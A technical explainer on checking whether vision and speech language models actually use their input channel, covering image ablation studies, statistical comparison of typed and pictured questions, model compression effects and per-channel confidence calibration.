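Moonshot AI published a larger set of checks with its Kimi K2.6 model. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had reported odd benchmark scores from other companies' services. Many of these scores came from using the wrong settings for choosing tokens, but Moonshot found stark differences between its own service and others on one benchmark, and further tests showed that such differences were widespread. Two of the six checks concern images. OCRBench, which tests reading text in pictures, takes five minutes and catches gross faults, while MMMU-Pro tests whether the software prepares varied pictures correctly. Moonshot's own service scores 91.0 on OCRBench and 78.8 on MMMU-Pro. All six checks together take about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each.

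The set also includes AIME 2025, a text-only mathematics contest with a reference score of 98.4. A host that matches this score but gets 80 on OCRBench probably has a fault in its image handling. Small differences are weaker evidence of a fault, because OCRBench has 1,000 questions and chance alone could move a score of 91 by nearly two points either way. The comparison also can't detect a fault that is present in Moonshot's own service. NVIDIA has also adopted the verifier, which it cites as the source of the multimodal scores in its description of the earlier Kimi K2.5.

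### Removing or replacing the input

After confirming that the file arrives intact, the tester repeats the test without it and compares the results. Asadi and colleagues' mirage score is based on this comparison, which also needs the correction for lucky guesses. The tester should send no file at all rather than a black or gray picture, which is a different input. Researchers often use such a picture because some models don't accept a request without an image.

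In *Seeing without Looking*, a workshop paper from the computer vision conference CVPR, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, mostly on 300 questions from POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present in an image. With "no image", which according to the paper's supplement meant a plain black picture, nearly all the models got about 50% right. Lan and colleagues describe this as close to chance. But in a version that allowed "unknown" as an answer, six of the seven said "yes" to at most one of the 149 questions about objects in the original photographs. They answered "no" almost every time, which is correct for a black picture, so they weren't guessing. About half of those answers counted as wrong because POPE's labels describe the original photographs.

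Open requests gave a different result. When Qwen3-VL-8B was asked to describe the black picture, 95.5% of its descriptions mentioned at least one unsupported object, compared with 32.8% for the original pictures. According to the supplement, the scoring software may handle such unusual descriptions badly, but the contrast is a reason to test both kinds of question.

On A-OKVQA, a test with four options per question, the models got 38% to 51% of answers right when the picture was replaced with a black one, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. The wording of the questions evidently helps considerably in finding the answer without the picture.

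Replacing the file is more informative when the replacement has a different correct answer. If the question is "What number is on the bus?" and the picture shows bus 27, the tester can send a picture of bus 14 and then one of a kitchen. A model that uses its image channel should answer "27", then "14", then that there is no bus. If it answers "27" each time, it is getting the number from the prompt or from training. If the correct answer stays the same after the swap, as when Lotfinia and colleagues exchanged X-rays with the same label, the test can't show whether the model used the picture or made a fixed guess.

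### Weakening only the relevant evidence

Zhang's Visual Sensitivity Index is measured by blurring the part of the picture that the question is about. Lan and colleagues removed the object from the picture, using POPE questions whose correct answer was "yes". In one version they blacked out the area inside the object's outline, and in another the whole rectangle around it. In a third, they had a Gemini model replace the object with an unrelated one and checked the results by hand, which left 117 usable pictures. The table shows how often the models still said the original object was there.

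| Model | Original | Outline blacked out | Rectangle blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |

The middle columns are weak evidence of a fault. A black shape with the outline of a baseball glove, at the end of a fielder's arm, is good evidence of a glove, so a person might well answer "yes" too. A black rectangle hides the object but gives no reason to think it is gone.

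The last column gives much stronger evidence, because something else is visibly in the object's place. On POPE's ordinary questions about absent objects, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly said "yes" only 4% of the time and Qwen3-VL-4B about 1%. After the replacement, the rates were 63% and 27%. The surroundings must have a large effect on the answer, unless the editing left traces of the old object. Asking the models to name the new object would help settle this. If a model says the fielder is holding a teapot but also says there is a glove, it has detected the new object and is still answering from the surroundings.

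The same column shows that some models do use the evidence in the image. Qwen3-VL-8B answered "yes" for 84% of the blacked-out rectangles but only 34% of the replaced objects, so its answer often depended on what the image showed there.

Token probabilities reveal changes that the answers hide. Lan and colleagues computed the margin

$$\Delta = \log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no}),$$

which is positive when the model prefers "yes". According to the supplement, the average fell from 4.56 with the original picture to 2.20 with the outline blacked out and 1.14 with the rectangle blacked out. These margins correspond to odds of about 96 to 1, 9 to 1 and 3 to 1. The most likely answer is "yes" at all three, so accuracy alone would miss most of the decline. Many closed models don't return these probabilities. A tester can then repeat a question 20 times at a setting that samples answers at random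 and count how often each one appears.

The equivalent test for recordings changes one sound and keeps the voice, as in Mangla's phone calls with and without a medical monitor beeping. Silencing the whole recording during the beeps would also remove any words spoken at the same time.

### Degrading the whole input in steps

Lan and colleagues deleted a random 75% of the image tokens just before the language core, and accuracy on POPE fell by only about 3% for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL-4B. When they deleted 25%, two larger models did slightly better than with all the tokens.

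Randomly deleting 75% of the image tokens is a fair way to test whether a model needs every token. It is a poor test of whether the model needs the visual evidence, because some of that evidence is likely to survive. An object that covers 5% of a LLaVA-1.5 picture takes up about 29 of the 576 tokens, and the probability that random deletion removes all of them is $0.75^{29}$, or about 0.02%. The encoder has also mixed information between patches before the deletion, as Lan and colleagues point out, so the remaining tokens may describe parts of the picture whose own tokens are missing.

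Damage to the picture itself avoids the second problem. Lan and colleagues blacked out parts of each picture or mixed it with random noise. These are LLaVA-1.5's results in the version that allowed "unknown":

| Picture | All questions | Object present | Object absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| Top half black | 88.3% | 77.9% | 98.7% |
| Three quarters black | 78.3% | 61.1% | 95.4% |
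| Half noise | 91.0% | 87.9% | 94.0% |
| Three quarters noise | 73.7% | 53.0% | 94.0% |
| All black | 50.3% | 0% | 100% |

Lan and colleagues conclude that benchmark accuracy is insensitive to severe damage, but the two right-hand columns suggest a narrower conclusion. With three quarters of the picture black, LLaVA-1.5 lost about 16 points overall but 31 points on questions about objects that were present. The overall loss is about half as large because it includes questions about absent objects, and covering a picture can't make an absent fork appear. A model that always says "no" still gets half the answers right on a balanced yes-or-no test, so overall accuracy can't be expected to fall in proportion to the damage.

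If a developer speeds up a model by discarding image tokens and POPE accuracy hardly changes, the model may still have lost small details. Reporting results separately for present and absent objects takes no extra effort, and small objects should have their own row in the results table.

A useful series of degraded images has at least four or five levels, with the mildest close to what users send, such as slightly blurred, heavily compressed or poorly lit photographs. People should answer the same questions at each level. If they also fail at a level, the model's failure there isn't a defect in its image channel. For speech, the levels can be signal-to-noise ratios, as in Billa's tests with babble noise, and the natural comparison is a cascade that uses the same language model.

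### The same questions as text: a worked example

The next step is to compare the channel with typed text. Suppose a tester types 1,000 questions and renders each one as a picture, as in the rendered-text benchmarks described earlier. The model gets 900 right as text and 820 as images.

| | Right as image | Wrong as image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right as text | 780 | 120 | 900 |
| Wrong as text | 40 | 60 | 100 |
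| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

McNemar's test asks whether a gap like this could be chance. It ignores the 780 questions that were right in both forms and the 60 that were wrong in both, because they don't favor either one. If the form made no difference, each of the other 160 would be equally likely to fall on either side, about 80 and 80. With $b$ questions right only as text and $c$ right only as images, the statistic is

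$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(120-40)^2}{160} = 40.$$

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 40 less than once in a billion. The gap is 8 points, with a 95% range of roughly 5.6 to 10.4. These figures are valid only if the questions are independent. If the tester had asked ten questions about each of 100 documents, one badly rendered document could produce ten errors at once, and the result would look more certain than it is.

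The test shows that images lower accuracy, but not why. The tester next has the model transcribe the pictures of the 120 items that it got wrong only when they were shown as images. It transcribes 70 correctly and 50 wrongly. These counts don't show that reading errors cause 42% of the failures, or that the language core causes the other 58%.

Suppose a model answers 780 picture questions correctly and 120 wrongly, and 50 of the 120 failures have bad transcripts. Some of those errors may not matter, since a missing comma rarely changes an answer, while a 7 misread as a 1 often does. To check, the tester can type each faulty transcript back in as a question. The misreading is enough to explain the failure only if the model gives the same wrong answer again. The tester also needs to know how often the model misreads pictures that it answers correctly. If it transcribed 78 of the 780 wrongly,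 or 10%, then 12 of the 120 failures would have bad transcripts even if reading had nothing to do with the failures, so misreading could account for about 38 of them. If it had misread 42% of the 780, the same rate as among the failures, there would be no sign that the transcription errors mattered.

The 70 good transcripts show that the letters can be recovered from the picture, which rules out lost pixels as the cause. But the model may still have misread the picture while solving the problem, a possibility that van Sprang and colleagues' transcription check also left open. It may also have skipped its reasoning, as Qwen3-VL-8B did with pictures of math problems.

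Some of the 120 are probably random errors. The model got 40 other questions right only as pictures, and unless the pictures helped with those, a similar number of the 120 could also be accidental. Running the typed questions a second time would measure how much the answers vary by chance. If the model gets 35 right only in the first run and 35 right only in the second, its answers vary even when the input channel stays the same.

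To test speech input, the tester replaces the picture with a recording of the question and should check the recording before using it. A synthetic voice might read "x²" as "x two", which changes the question.

### A compressed model and a very small one

Testing each channel separately is especially important when a developer shrinks a model to run on a phone or in a car. One way to shrink a model is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Using 4 bits instead of 16 reduces the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model from about 14 gigabytes to 3.5, but it also makes each weight less precise, which may reduce accuracy on text and images by different amounts.

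*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compressed to 4 bits, with SmolVLM2-500M, which has 500 million parameters at 16 bits. Each model answered 2,000 questions about photographs and wrote 2,000 captions. Qwen got 55.6% of the questions right and SmolVLM2 got 47.8%. On captions, Qwen scored 91.0% and SmolVLM2 scored 92.2%, but a caption counted as right if it shared a single content word with the reference, so a poor description could easily pass.

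All 4,000 of those pictures were clean. Erol blurred only 100, at one fairly mild level, and chose pictures that both models had answered correctly. Each model then got 97 right, and each failed on three that the other got right. With $b = c = 3$, McNemar's statistic is 0, though Erol reports $p = 0.68$ because of a correction for small counts. This result doesn't show that the two models are equally robust, because they differed on only six pictures, and only a six-to-zero split would have passed the usual 5% threshold.

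Erol also ran the uncompressed Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same pictures. It scored 97% on both the clean and the blurred versions, while the compressed model fell from 100% to 97%. The compressed model started at 100% only because Erol had selected pictures that it got right, so its drop may come entirely from the selection. Erol instead takes the drop as a sign that compression adds sensitivity to blur.

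The comparison with SmolVLM2 can't isolate the effect of compression either, because the two models differ in size, precision and design, as Erol acknowledges. A cleaner test would run the 4-bit and 16-bit versions of one model on the same unselected questions, presented both as text and as images. If compression lowered the score by 1 point on text and 5 on images, the extra 4-point loss would come from the image channel.

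One of Erol's tests shows why the text version is necessary. He took an answer the model had got right and asked it whether it was true that this was not shown in the picture. SmolVLM2 wrongly agreed 98% of the time on the question set and 100% on the captions. The compressed Qwen rejected the false statement 49% of the time on the question set and 86% on the captions. Its scores may be too high, because the software accepted any reply with "no" in its first 20 characters and would have counted "Yes, it is not shown" as right. SmolVLM2 had already given the correct answer from the same picture, so the negative wording probably caused its failure, not the image input. Replacing the picture with a typed description would test this directly.

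Erol also had GPT-4o sort 400 errors into types such as overlooked objects, wrong details and answers based on expectation. Erol gave it the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but not the picture. Labels like these describe an error but can't show which part of the model caused it.

### Conflicts and internal vectors

A conflict test comes late in the sequence of tests because, like the text influence rate, it uses only questions the model answers correctly from the picture or recording alone. In half the cases, the text should be right and the picture or recording wrong or unclear, so that a model can't get a perfect score by always ignoring the text.

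If the model's weights are open, a probe such as VELens can then test whether the evidence was present in the remaining errors. Lan and colleagues took a more general measurement and found that vectors from different regions of a picture become more alike in the deeper layers of the encoder. They propose this as a reason why models depend so little on local detail. The similarity is only suggestive, because a large component shared by all patches raises it without erasing the smaller differences between them, which the language model may still be able to use. A probe for the particular object, before and after it disappears from the picture, would better match the behavior they want to explain.

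### Confidence in each channel

A system that is wrong about one picture in five can still be useful if it can tell which answers to withhold. That requires confidence scores that mean the same thing in each channel. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of its answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right. The usual summary sorts answers into groups by confidence and computes the expected calibration error,

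$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,|a_m - c_m|,$$

where $n_m$ of the $N$ answers are in group $m$, $a_m$ is their accuracy and $c_m$ their average confidence.

Erol measured confidence as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. The compressed Qwen model's confidence was about 0.999 on all 2,000 questions about photographs, but only 55.6% of its answers were right. All the answers fall in the same confidence group, so the calibration error is $|0.556 - 0.999| = 0.443$. A confidence threshold can't separate right answers from wrong ones when they all have the same score.

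The number is suspicious. Erol suggests that short answers may explain it, but the confidence was nearly the same on all 2,000 captions, which a model could word in many ways. The software may have read the probabilities after a setting had sharpened them, and a tester who finds a constant like this should check for that before attributing it to the model. SmolVLM2 was too confident on the questions, but its confidence on captions was mostly between 0.37 and 0.63, even though 92% of them counted as right. The caption score probably reflects uncertainty about wording rather than the picture. For yes-or-no questions, the probability of the first answer token is a better measure.

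The tester should plot calibration separately for typed, pictured and spoken versions of the same questions. Suppose that answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right 95% of the time for typed questions and 75% of the time for photographs. Whether to answer depends on the cost of an error. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs $k$ and declining is worth 0, then answering pays when the probability $p$ of being right satisfies

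$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

With $k = 4$ the threshold is 0.8, so the system should answer the typed question and decline the photograph, even though the model reports the same confidence for both. With a single threshold set on text, the system would answer both.

Letting the model answer "unknown" works only for some models. When Lan and colleagues added that option and mixed the pictures with 75% noise, Qwen3-VL-32B chose it for 81% of the questions and Gemma-3-12B for 78%. Of the other five models, Molmo chose it for 16% and the other four for 3% or less. The two that used it most didn't benefit equally. Qwen3-VL-32B answered 57 of the 300 questions and got 45 right, or 79%, compared with 60% when it had to answer everything. Gemma answered 65, said "yes" to all of them and got 39 right, or 60%.

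Confidence scores also miss some errors. Wang and colleagues found that audio models were about as confident with false descriptions as with true ones, so a system needs other reasons to decline, such as a failed file check, a missing attachment, or disagreement between two ways of reaching the answer. In the worked example, a system that answered only when the typed and pictured versions agreed would give 780 right answers and at most 60 wrong ones. At least 93% of its answers would be right, compared with 82% from the pictures alone, but it would decline at least 160 questions. A deployed system has no typed version, so it would have to compare the answer from the picture with an answer from the model's own transcript. That catches fewer errors, because a digit too small to read can make both answers wrong. In those cases, asking for a sharper photograph is more useful than trying the same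 one again.
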